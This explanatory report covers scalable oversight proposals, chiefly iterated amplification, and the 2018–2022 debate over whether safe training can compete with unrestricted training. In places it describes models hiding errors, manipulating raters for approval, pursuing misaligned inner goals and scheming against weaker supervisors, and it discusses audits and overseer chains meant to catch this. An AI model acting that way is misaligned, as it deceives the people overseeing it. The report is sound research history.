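# Iterated amplification and rival proposals for supervising advanced AI: which ones researchers thought competitive, and why views shifted around 2020 to 2022

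## The problem of supervising a stronger system, and what "competitive" meant

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Scalable oversight is the branch that deals with supervising systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Modern AI systems learn from a training signal, which is a set of examples or scores that marks some outputs as better than others. For many useful tasks, people have to supply that signal, and this becomes difficult when the system is better at the task than they are. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

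"Scalable oversight" had a milder meaning at first. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes two difficulties, that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that some behavior is too complex for humans to evaluate well. A bigger budget helps with the first but much less with the second, which the proposals in this report were meant to address.

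Three proposals drew most of the attention between 2018 and 2022. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, and the model then learns to match the result. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, people use models they have already trained to help them judge the next one. Researchers hoped each method would produce AI that was safe and could keep up with AI trained without such safeguards, but they disagreed about whether any of the methods could do both.

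The cast was small. Paul Christiano, according to the introduction to an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI, eventually ran its language model alignment team, and sat on the board of Ought, a research non-profit that studied how people solve problems in small pieces. Geoffrey Irving, also at OpenAI, was first author of the debate paper. Jan Leike was first author of the reward modeling paper at DeepMind, the London laboratory under Google's parent company. Evan Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Relations between the camps were friendly but unresolved: a summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes the many disagreements between Christiano and MIRI as messy and not yet precise. The founding papers, in order:

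- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, the usual origin of the term "scalable oversight".
- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, on learning a goal from human comparisons.
- May 2018: *AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.
- October 2018: *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, on iterated amplification.
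- November 2018: *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, which includes the recursive version.
- June 2019: *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, on models that learn goals of their own.
- May 2020: *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, by Hubinger, the first side-by-side comparison.

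### When nobody can grade the work

Suppose the manager of a small firm orders an accounting program and receives two million lines of code. Reading it carefully, at 200 lines an hour, would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. So the manager clicks through the screens, runs last year's figures, checks that the totals agree, and approves the program.

The manager could train an AI programmer in two ways. In the first, the manager writes programs and the model learns to copy them, so it ends up programming roughly as well as the manager, who could not have written this one. In the second, the model writes the programs and the manager scores them. This works better, but the scores reflect only what the manager can find in an afternoon of clicking. A program that mishandles leap years scores the same as one that gets them right, and a program that hides its errors may even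 score higher than one that reports them, because it looks cleaner. Training hard on those scores makes the model better at passing the manager's inspection, but not necessarily at getting the accounting right.

The example is less far-fetched now than it was in 2018. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how human reviewers could keep up when automated research produces large amounts of code and many experiments.

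Irving and colleagues ranked tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can label a photograph or steer a robotic gripper, so a model can learn by imitating them. They can't demonstrate a backflip with an oddly jointed robot, but they can recognize one, so a model can learn from their ratings. On harder tasks, people can do neither, because the behavior is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to spot. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy, frontier science and the security of a large computer network as examples.

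A system could be trained on long-term results instead of a judge's evaluations, such as a decade of economic growth after a policy change, but it would learn very slowly. In practice, developers use a short-term proxy. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei considered user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and probably tracks long-term benefit to society reasonably well until a system starts maximizing it. The system can then score well by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

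### Learning a reward from comparisons

All the later proposals build on a form of reinforcement learning that uses people's ratings. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had a neural network learn the reward from people's choices. This network is called a reward model, and the technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

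Three processes run side by side. The system acts, and reinforcement learning pushes it toward whatever the reward model currently scores highly. Meanwhile a person watches pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better (or that they are equal, or impossible to compare). The reward model then trains on those choices. Write R(A) for the reward that the model predicts over the whole of clip A, and R(B) likewise. The model's forecast of the person's choice is

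P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If clip A has a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1, the forecast is about 88% for A. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the person picks A and about 2.1 if the person picks B, so an unexpected choice of B raises B's reward a good deal relative to A's. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the odds that one beats the other. The experimenters also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the forecast never rises above 95%.

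The method worked well on eight simulated robotics tasks, where 700 human comparisons were enough for it to perform nearly as well as a system with access to the true reward. Results were less consistent on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior with no obvious formula, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and an Atari run cost an estimated $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage. For tasks that people can judge at a glance, this solves much of the cost problem.

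Two of the failures are relevant to what came later. When the experimenters collected all the comparisons at the start, some systems learned to play Pong in endlessly repeating rallies, neither losing points nor scoring them. A reward model is reliable only near behavior that people have already judged, and optimization moves a system away from that behavior. The other failure was in the game Qbert. With a simulated judge that knew the true score, the system eventually came near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, but with human judges it never got past the first level. The experimenters suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing to watch. If they were right, this is a small example of the accounting program problem, because the method fell short when the person judging could not tell what was going on.

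Leike and colleagues valued reward modeling because it separates what to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from how to achieve it, which the agent learns through reinforcement learning. A developer can switch to a stronger learning algorithm and keep the reward model. The researchers acknowledged that this approach assumes evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior for many tasks. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as finding the answer, but they argued that also asking for an explanation usually makes evaluation easier again. The assumption is plausible, but evaluation can still be too hard for a person, as it is for the manager who can't check two million lines even though checking them is easier than writing them.

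### Outer and inner alignment

Even with a perfect reward model, the trained system could pursue a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues gave the two problems their now-standard names. Outer alignment is the match between the objective developers train for and what they intend, and inner alignment is the match between that objective and the goal, if any, that the trained model pursues. In their toy example, a system earns reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red clutter, the system may navigate competently to the clutter. That would be a failure of inner alignment but not outer alignment, because the reward was right. Better judges help mainly with the outer problem, and Hubinger later complained that most writing on amplification, debate and reward modeling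 had neglected the inner one.

### Why safety was not enough

Christiano argued in February 2017 that a safe method also has to be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the best unsafe alternative. Safety alone is easy, he pointed out, because a developer can avoid building a dangerous AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. If a safe method is much slower or weaker, a cautious developer who adopts it falls behind, and the developers who accept the most risk build the most capable systems. Governments could in principle require the safe method, but the less competitive it is, the harder it is to get every company and country to comply. Christiano also argued that researchers can deceive themselves about the sacrifice a method requires. They can usually tell whether there is one, but they are bad at estimating its size and are tempted to assume it will be tolerable.

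The usual name for the sacrifice is the alignment tax. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one, counting developer time, computing and lost performance as well as money. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system makes it useless. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that Christiano gave in August 2019, crediting the idea to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about added development time, while Christiano's talk stressed lost competence, and aligning a system can cause one without the other.

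Hubinger split competitiveness along much the same line. Training competitiveness asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could afford the training method without throwing that lead away. Performance competitiveness asks whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI for. Take a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival, with made-up numbers:

| | Training time | Jobs done well, out of 100 |
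|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 12 months | 90 |
| Safe method A | 13 months | 45 |
| Safe method B | 30 months | 88 |

The rival will finish its own unrestricted system in month 18. Method A lets the developer finish five months earlier, so it is competitive on training, but its system can't do half the work customers want, and they will go elsewhere for that. Method B produces a system nearly as good as the unrestricted one, but a year after the rival's is on the market. Training competitiveness depends on the developer's lead as well as on the method. With a 20-month lead, the developer could use method B and still finish two months before the rival.

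Researchers also had different standards for competitiveness. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned training to have no drawbacks in cost or performance. Christiano would accept some overhead as long as its share of total resources shrank toward zero as systems grew more powerful. Hubinger's standard for training is looser, since a developer can use up part of a lead and still meet it. A method that always adds 10% to the cost of training fails Leike's standard and Christiano's, and probably meets Hubinger's. Some of the later disagreement about whether a proposal was "competitive" could therefore have remained even if researchers had agreed on the facts.

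The strict versions also have a drawback. If no method can meet them, researchers may never prove it, and could spend years on an impossible target when a merely decent method would have been enough. Hubinger countered that the "do nothing" proposal is perfectly safe but helps nobody. Safe methods also compare better with unrestricted development than they first appear to, because on tasks beyond human scale an unrestricted developer has no good training signal either, only a proxy such as user satisfaction. A method that supplied a real signal could make systems more capable as well as safer, which was one of the two reasons Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei gave for working on amplification.

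## Iterated amplification: how it works and what its first experiment showed

A manager who can't check two million lines of code alone could probably do it with a few hundred capable assistants, each checking one piece and reporting back. In iterated amplification, copies of the model being trained give a person that kind of help.

Hubinger writes H for the person, M for the current model and Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. Each round starts with amplification, in which H splits a hard question into smaller ones, puts those to M and combines the answers. Developers then carry out distillation by training M to give Amp(M)'s answer directly, without the intermediate steps. The next round starts with the newly trained M.

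In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano gives the example of someone asking whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, which the model can't answer. H asks the model how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Once the model has learned to answer such comparisons directly, H can use one as a single step in answering a harder question, such as how to separate a mixture of the two.

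The loop can start with an untrained model. Its answers are random at first, so H ignores them and answers the questions a person can answer alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) briefly explains Christiano's scheme, but it starts from an assistant of nearly human ability. A commenter called this misleading and reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct it.

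### The comparison with Go

Christiano and Cotra both explained the idea using AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned without studying human games. Its neural network selects promising moves for a given board position. The program then runs 1,600 steps of search, exploring how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to predict the move the search selects. The next search starts from better initial choices, so it finds even better moves, and the network is then trained to predict those.

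In amplification, H and the assistants take the place of the search, and M takes the place of the network. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), Christiano suggested that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer might make it more capable without changing its intentions. He did not want to use game-style search in the real world, because a search that optimizes hard enough for a simple goal would not stay aligned.

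A commenter on that post pointed out a gap in the analogy. Every game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play badly, and the result gives the network an outside check. Amplification has no such check, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), draws the same contrast between AlphaGo Zero's method, which reinforces an existing training signal, and amplification, which has to build one from scratch.

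### A tree of a million people

Suppose H asks ten subquestions for every question, and each new model perfectly matches the amplified system it learned from. The first model imitates one person working alone. The second imitates a person who consults ten such people, which makes 11. In general,

people in the new tree = 1 + 10 × people in the old tree

so the count goes 1, 11, 111, 1,111 and so on. The seventh model imitates a tree with six levels below the root, which has 1,111,111 nodes, each of them a person answering one question. If every person spent 15 minutes, the whole tree would take about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of full-time work.

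Nobody has to run that tree, because in each round H answers a question with ten calls to the current model, and the seventh model answers in a single pass. The model need not contain anything resembling the tree either. Christiano and colleagues explained in their October 2018 paper on the method that the decomposition serves only to produce training data, and that the model may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Such shortcuts matter because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving it in one go.

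If the levels continue without end, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". On AXRP, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described it as one account of what a good answer is, namely the answer a person would give with more time and resources. HCH makes that specific by letting the person put subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same with further copies. A real model would reach HCH only with unlimited data, size and training time. HCH is still useful to theorists as a ceiling, since imitation of this kind can't teach a task that HCH can't do. It also lets them replace a question about machine learning with one about people, which is whether an enormous, well-organized committee would be wise and trustworthy if each member saw only a small part of the problem.

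### Copying answers or winning approval

Developers can do the distillation step by imitation, training M to reproduce Amp(M)'s answers. They can also use approval, where M proposes an answer, H scores it with M's help, and M learns to get high scores.

Imitation has the simpler safety argument because every node in the limiting tree is a person whom developers can choose and instruct. But a model trained by imitation can't produce anything that a tree of people couldn't. Hubinger gives the example of an intuitive flash of insight. If some problems need one, and no set of subquestions can replace it, the model won't solve them.

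If M is trained for H's approval, it can propose ideas that no person would have had. People are often better at recognizing good ideas than at coming up with them, so the system could end up stronger. But the limit changes from HCH to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model maximizes the approval of a person who relies on an older model. A safety argument has to cover all those models, any of which may have learned to win approval with convincing but wrong answers. Hubinger noted that such answers can also distort judgments about competitiveness. If bad ideas take years to fail, the approval version will look better than it is until they do. H could instead score each proposal by how close it is to what H would have answered before seeing it. That restores HCH as the limit, and presumably caps the system's ability at HCH's again.

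A commenter under Cotra's post considered the imitation version safe and the approval version unsafe, and asked for separate names so that people would stop confusing them. They were easy to confuse because Christiano's own plan combined them. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the idea that the agenda relies on imitation alone as a common misconception. In that plan, imitation helps get each new model started, but most of the assurance of safety comes from rewarding the model for behavior its overseers approve of and questioning it about its reasons.

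### What the scheme needs

In its announcement, OpenAI said the scheme requires that a person can identify the smaller components of a given piece of a hard task, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. For example, a person could split the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces might be judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

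Christiano and colleagues gave a longer example, in which H compares two designs for a public transit system. H asks about usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost leads to questions about construction and maintenance, and the one about construction leads to a search for comparable projects. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much disruption to accept during construction, and the researchers hoped the model would learn these along with the facts. They also argued that a small improvement is enough. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the single copy can still learn from the result. The copies can work one after another, and they don't have competing personal interests.

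Some tasks may be impossible to split into smaller ones. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a textbook on general relativity written by people who have never encountered calculus and who each work for one day. None of them could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. He called this a hard problem and offered no solution. Ought set out to test whether real people can divide up real problems.

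Amplification and distillation also each have to preserve alignment, which Cotra listed as two separate requirements. Amplification can fail to do so even when every assistant means well. In an example from the FAQ, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes raising the number of views. Another group, not knowing what the views are for, counts each view three times.

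In distillation, the new model might learn something other than what its overseer intended. The FAQ argues that the supervisor should be able to detect any scheme by the new model, because that model, though stronger than its predecessor, is much weaker than the amplified system supervising it. Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so the supervisor makes them at random and penalizes subversion heavily, much as a tax authority audits a few returns. The plan works only if the model can explain its reasoning in terms the supervisor can follow. The FAQ lists this as a major open problem, and Christiano was concentrating on it at the time.

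Finally, errors must not build up from round to round. Suppose H never makes a mistake but needs all ten subanswers to be right, and each distillation makes 1% of the answers wrong. The first model is then right 99% of the time, the second about 90%, the third 33%, and the fourth about once in 70,000 questions. Errors usually build up more slowly on real questions, since H can notice when two answers conflict and ask again. Christiano also proposed "reliability amplification", which combines several unreliable answers into a more reliable one. If a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of five copies is right 94% of the time, and a vote of eleven copies 99%. But the calculation assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently, and copies of the same model often make the same ones.

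Researchers have since tried to measure how quickly trust declines along a chain of supervisors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a process in which each system, once trusted, oversees a stronger one. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the overseer and the strongest system, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three others. It fell further when the systems being overseen were stronger. These estimates are a reason not to assume that such a chain will stay reliable, although the games did not test amplification itself.

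### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. One of them, permutation powering, works like a room of 64 lockers, each containing a slip with a locker number, with every number used once. The question might be which locker you reach by starting at locker 5 and following 13 slips. H first asks the model which locker is six steps from locker 5. If the model replies 22, H asks which locker is six steps from locker 22. If it then replies 40, H reads the slip in locker 40, which gives the answer. The six-step questions split into three-step ones in the same way.

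In this experiment, H was a short program that the researchers wrote for each puzzle, rather than a person. The program chose the subquestions and combined the replies. It could look up single facts, such as the number on one slip, and always got the right answer, but it never had the solution to the whole puzzle.

| Task | What the model had to work out | Calls to the stand-in for H |
|---|---|---|
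| Permutation powering | Where a chain of up to 63 steps leads | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by a group of connected points, among 64 points in all | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**` | 10,000 |

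The researchers needed few calls even to this stand-in, because they trained a second network to predict its decisions. That network then took over H's role and, together with the current model, produced the answers the model trained on. Training began with puzzles of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever the model matched at least 85% of its training answers.

For comparison, the researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train the same kind of model on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers. But it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If an expert had to supply this data by hand, that difference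 would decide whether the training was affordable.

The experiment partly addressed the worry that iterated amplification has no outside measure of success like the result of a Go game. A reply in the discussion of Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post acknowledged that the Go program was better grounded, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments. The model was trained only to match a system built from copies of itself, and that system changed as the model improved, yet training stayed stable. Errors passed from level to level. At each depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once, but the drop was small enough for the model to keep learning.

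*Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a later hobby-sized experiment on the 2018 system, found that the model could become more reliable than the overseer it learned from. One plausible reason is that random mistakes are harder to learn than the rule behind the right answers. According to the experiment's write-up, such a small setup yields few insights.

The experiment gives little evidence about tasks such as designing transit systems or setting economic policy. The researchers acknowledged that it didn't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn to imitate them doing it. The puzzles came with a known way to split them, and the stand-in for H had none of a person's fatigue, confusion or uncertainty about values. The range of training questions already covered every subquestion that would come up, which a designer would have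 to arrange deliberately for realistic work. The researchers could also check the final answers, which nobody can do on the tasks amplification is meant for. The experiment couldn't test whether distillation preserves alignment, because a small network that adds up function values has no intentions to preserve.

### Why proponents expected it to be competitive

The case for competitiveness was that the trained system is an ordinary neural network, even though its training answers represent years of work by an imagined committee. Cotra reported that Christiano therefore expected it to cost about as much to run as a system trained with conventional reinforcement learning. Using the full tree for every answer would be far too slow.

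Training costs were less certain, and Cotra left them as an open question. The hope was that developers would need the expensive amplified overseer only occasionally. If they consult it on one training question in a thousand, and each consultation costs fifty times as much as an ordinary training question, training costs rise by 5%. The 2018 result was somewhat encouraging, since learning to split a question was much easier than learning to answer it. Christiano and colleagues expected this to hold for realistic tasks, though they thought those would need far more examples and perhaps a high-quality language model to stand in for H.

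Hubinger judged that imitative amplification would probably be competitive at thinking tasks such as general decision-making, provided that trained people can always break down problems they can't solve. He did not expect it to be competitive at fine motor control, which people can't easily put into words. That limitation would be acceptable if the main economic uses of advanced AI turned out to be intellectual work.

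The method was also meant to get better as machine learning did. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano wanted techniques that keep working when the underlying learning algorithms become much more powerful, and he thought most approaches would fail this test. A fixed reward formula, for example, becomes more dangerous as the system optimizing it becomes more capable. In amplification, a better learning algorithm gives H better assistants, so supervision improves along with the system being supervised. Christiano still considered it unsettled whether a group of AI systems would keep the preferences of its members, and whether the benefits of working as a group would outweigh the overhead of coordination.

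A comment under the AlphaGo Zero post quotes Christiano as writing in 2017 that there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning systems. Yudkowsky was much more doubtful. In March 2018, he objected in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could not see any one concrete setup in which all the parts worked together.

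## The dispute over whether amplification could keep up with unrestricted training

When Yudkowsky raised a difficulty, Christiano would give an answer that dealt with it but, in Yudkowsky's view, made another worse. MIRI published the exchange with Christiano's replies set between Yudkowsky's paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned at the start that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of the plan.

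He objects both that the finished system might be unsafe, because it might not want what the people inside it want, and that it might never become capable enough to matter. The easiest way to answer one kind of objection often makes the other harder to answer. For example, if short-lived workers can't do advanced mathematics, they can follow instructions they don't understand, but then their good intentions no longer make the system safe.

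### Well-meaning parts

The first safety objection is that a system built from aligned parts may not be aligned. Yudkowsky pictured the amplified system as people who each live for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole problem. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thought it could, and saw a problem in that because the person inside still wouldn't understand Chinese and so couldn't order the food they like. Similarly, workers who don't understand a plan can't tell whether it serves good or evil.

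Christiano replied that he had never relied on aligned parts making an aligned whole. He thought a system goes wrong when something in it optimizes for the wrong thing, so he wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. When a commenter objected that he was claiming to have removed the pressure toward misalignment, he answered that removing it was the goal and listed three ways it could return. People in the system might optimize deliberately to stay competitive, ideas might spread because they are good at spreading, or a participant might occasionally start pursuing harmful ends.

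This answers the simplest form of the objection. But it relies instead on the assumption that an enormous group can do very hard work without harmful optimization starting somewhere within it, which nobody had shown to be true.

### An idea with no everyday metaphor

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something the system couldn't do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries. A second derivative can be explained as something like acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the whole method in an engineering design.

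Yudkowsky's workers start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stop. He could see a long series of them inventing the method only by carrying out, step by step, a program that none of them understood, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. If so, the capability objection leads back to the safety objection.

He also doubted that adding more workers would keep helping. If a Go-playing network finds slightly better moves when it runs for longer, a second network can be trained to reach the first one's later conclusions faster, but it will stop improving if the first one does. Amplification likewise can't go beyond what its members would eventually work out. As Yudkowsky understood it, a realistic version would begin with agents less intelligent than the average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, living one day each, would ever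 invent the wheel.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person with unlimited time to think. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each worked only briefly, and he proposed testing this by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018, but he thought existing systems could do things that looked harder to him. He didn't know which tasks Yudkowsky would accept as harder.

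Yudkowsky also considered whether the group might succeed by running a search for whatever won its members' approval. He expected that a search much more capable than the members would produce results that manipulated them. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one", and described his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky as one about "the decomposability of cognitive work". He hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. Ought's trials with human participants were the most direct attempt to do so.

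One commenter thought it plausible that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week, even though together they would put in more than 800 years of full-time work. A scientist with a week can learn what earlier ones discovered and add to it, but ten minutes may be too short for that, in which case the knowledge ends up spread across many people, none of whom has all of it.

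The reply was that knowledge can be split too. Different people could each keep track of one condition that a theory has to meet, without any of them understanding the whole theory. Where a problem needs a flash of insight, the group could run a brute-force search and use decomposition only to check the results for danger, which is much less demanding than using it to solve the whole problem. But someone may still have to understand Hessian-free optimization to check a design based on it.

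### The trouble with imitation

Yudkowsky liked the plan's idea of imitating a person exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards what developers can check. They can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would do such a thing only if the person would.

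But he argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be harder to build a Go program whose moves scholars couldn't tell from those of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one that beats him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate a person perfectly would therefore have to be smarter than a person. Developers would need a dangerous superintelligence before they could take the first step, and other developers might use theirs sooner for something else.

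Less exact imitation needs a less powerful system, but Yudkowsky thought it could quickly lose the safety guarantee, depending on how the copy differs from the original. He would trust a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less intelligent. But a copy that merely passes for human in conversation gives no protection against anything people can't detect.

Christiano agreed with most of this. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible, and his plan used two other safeguards. The first was "informed oversight", in which a smarter overseer with some view into a weaker model's reasoning checks the model's proposals for harmful side effects. The second was a set of techniques for making a model reliable in the worst case, by finding the situations in which it would behave badly or proving that there are none. With both in place, an imperfect copy could make plenty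 of mistakes without working against anyone. Christiano wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either safeguard was impossible.

His plan survives the objection to exact imitation only if two unsolved problems can be solved. The first also depends on the capability question, because amplification is supposed to produce the smarter overseer. If people can't split up hard problems, the system will lack both the skill and the overseer it needs.

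Rohin Shah, whose newsletter summarized the exchange, was most worried by the objections about Hessian-free optimization and imitation. Shah had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be split up, but was optimistic that experiments would show whether this was true.

### What they agreed about

Some of the argument concerned a scheme that Christiano had largely given up. It called for training about a million systems to predict human behavior, in the hope that at least one would do so faithfully, and comparing them to identify the others. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times the resources, and Christiano agreed that such an increase would make the scheme unworkable. He had mentioned it as one possible approach, and now had more hope for verifying models and making their reasoning visible.

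Christiano was stricter than Yudkowsky about how much slowdown was acceptable. Yudkowsky suggested that a slowdown of about 20 times might be tolerable, while Christiano considered even 10 times "almost totally doomed". They therefore agreed that a safe method has to be competitive, but disagreed about whether amplification could be.

Christiano also called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate difficulties. Yudkowsky couldn't point to any paper from his own institute, MIRI, that would align an advanced system, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. But he thought the plan could work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano felt he was making steady progress, and argued that most of these problems would also affect the more abstract research that MIRI preferred.

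### Paying for objections

Christiano also sought criticism in *Prize for probable problems*, which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with a deadline of April 20, 2018. He already knew of many possible problems and wanted an argument showing that the natural ways of fixing a problem kept failing.

He also described what might make the approach fail. Some important part of thinking might be too large to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split safely into smaller parts. Amplification might magnify certain errors. Informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification worked. And corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction and keep its overseers in control, might turn out to be incoherent, too hard to learn, or too fragile to survive repeated amplification.

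The winning entries were mostly about safety. Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post and discussion on how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for an argument about "security amplification", the hope that a group is harder to manipulate than its members if each one sees only a little information. Langlois pointed out that systems made of very simple parts can often run any program, including one that an attacker has hidden in the input. Hackers already attack ordinary software this way, by stringing together harmless fragments of its own code. Langlois credited William Saunders with the point that people who see less are also worse at noticing an attack. A contributor posting as William_S received the remaining $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

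The prize had a narrow scope. Christiano's long-term goal was to find a safe counterpart for each powerful AI technique that worked nearly as well, but for the time being he was trying to match only two: model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't plan ahead with a model of the world, and planning systems like the one in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. He expected these to be the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term, and particularly hard to align.

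A commenter found this scope too convenient. The commenter argued that small pieces protect the people in the tree from manipulation, but a human translator relies on skills that can't be divided that way. A rival could use amplification with larger pieces and get better translations, so the method could be aligned or state of the art, but not both. Christiano answered that he was trying to compete only with particular techniques. He considered learning from people whose abilities are entangled with harmful behavior a separate problem, one that would exist without AI. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but a developer who used small pieces could still lose customers to the rival's translator.

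Another exchange concerned whether amplification could match the creative insight of a system trained by reinforcement learning. The reply was that amplification can use the same kind of search, as AlphaZero does. For example, a system looking for a string of zeros and ones that passes some test would first solve short cases, learn which partial strings look promising, and use that knowledge to search for longer ones. The critic responded that a rule the model has absorbed may not be available to it in a form that helps with longer strings. A defender of amplification suggested that only some rules would need to carry over, but wasn't sure that this fully solved the problem. Christiano thought that the search was feasible and that the difficulty was keeping harmful optimization out of it.

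He also said he would be pessimistic if the overhead stayed equal to the resources an unaligned system needs, and more pessimistic if it stayed at ten times that amount. If the overhead grew faster than the unaligned system's needs, he would consider the approach doomed.

### The handicap of having to trust the method

A more general objection appeared in January 2019, when LessWrong republished Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. A commenter named Ofer argued that ordinary training isn't safe in the distillation step, so developers have to restrict that step to methods they can trust, while developers who don't worry about safety can search every kind of network and training method for whatever works best. Ofer expected the unrestricted developers to win by a wide margin, but admitted having no strong evidence either way.

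Part of this is true by definition. People who don't care about trust can also use any method that people can trust, so the best trusted method can at most tie with the best method overall. The definition doesn't determine how far behind it must be. Wei Dai shared Ofer's expectation on the general grounds that optimizing for efficiency alone usually achieves more of it than optimizing for efficiency and safety together. But Dai was unsure how much weight to give Christiano's greater optimism, which rested on more detailed intuitions about the method.

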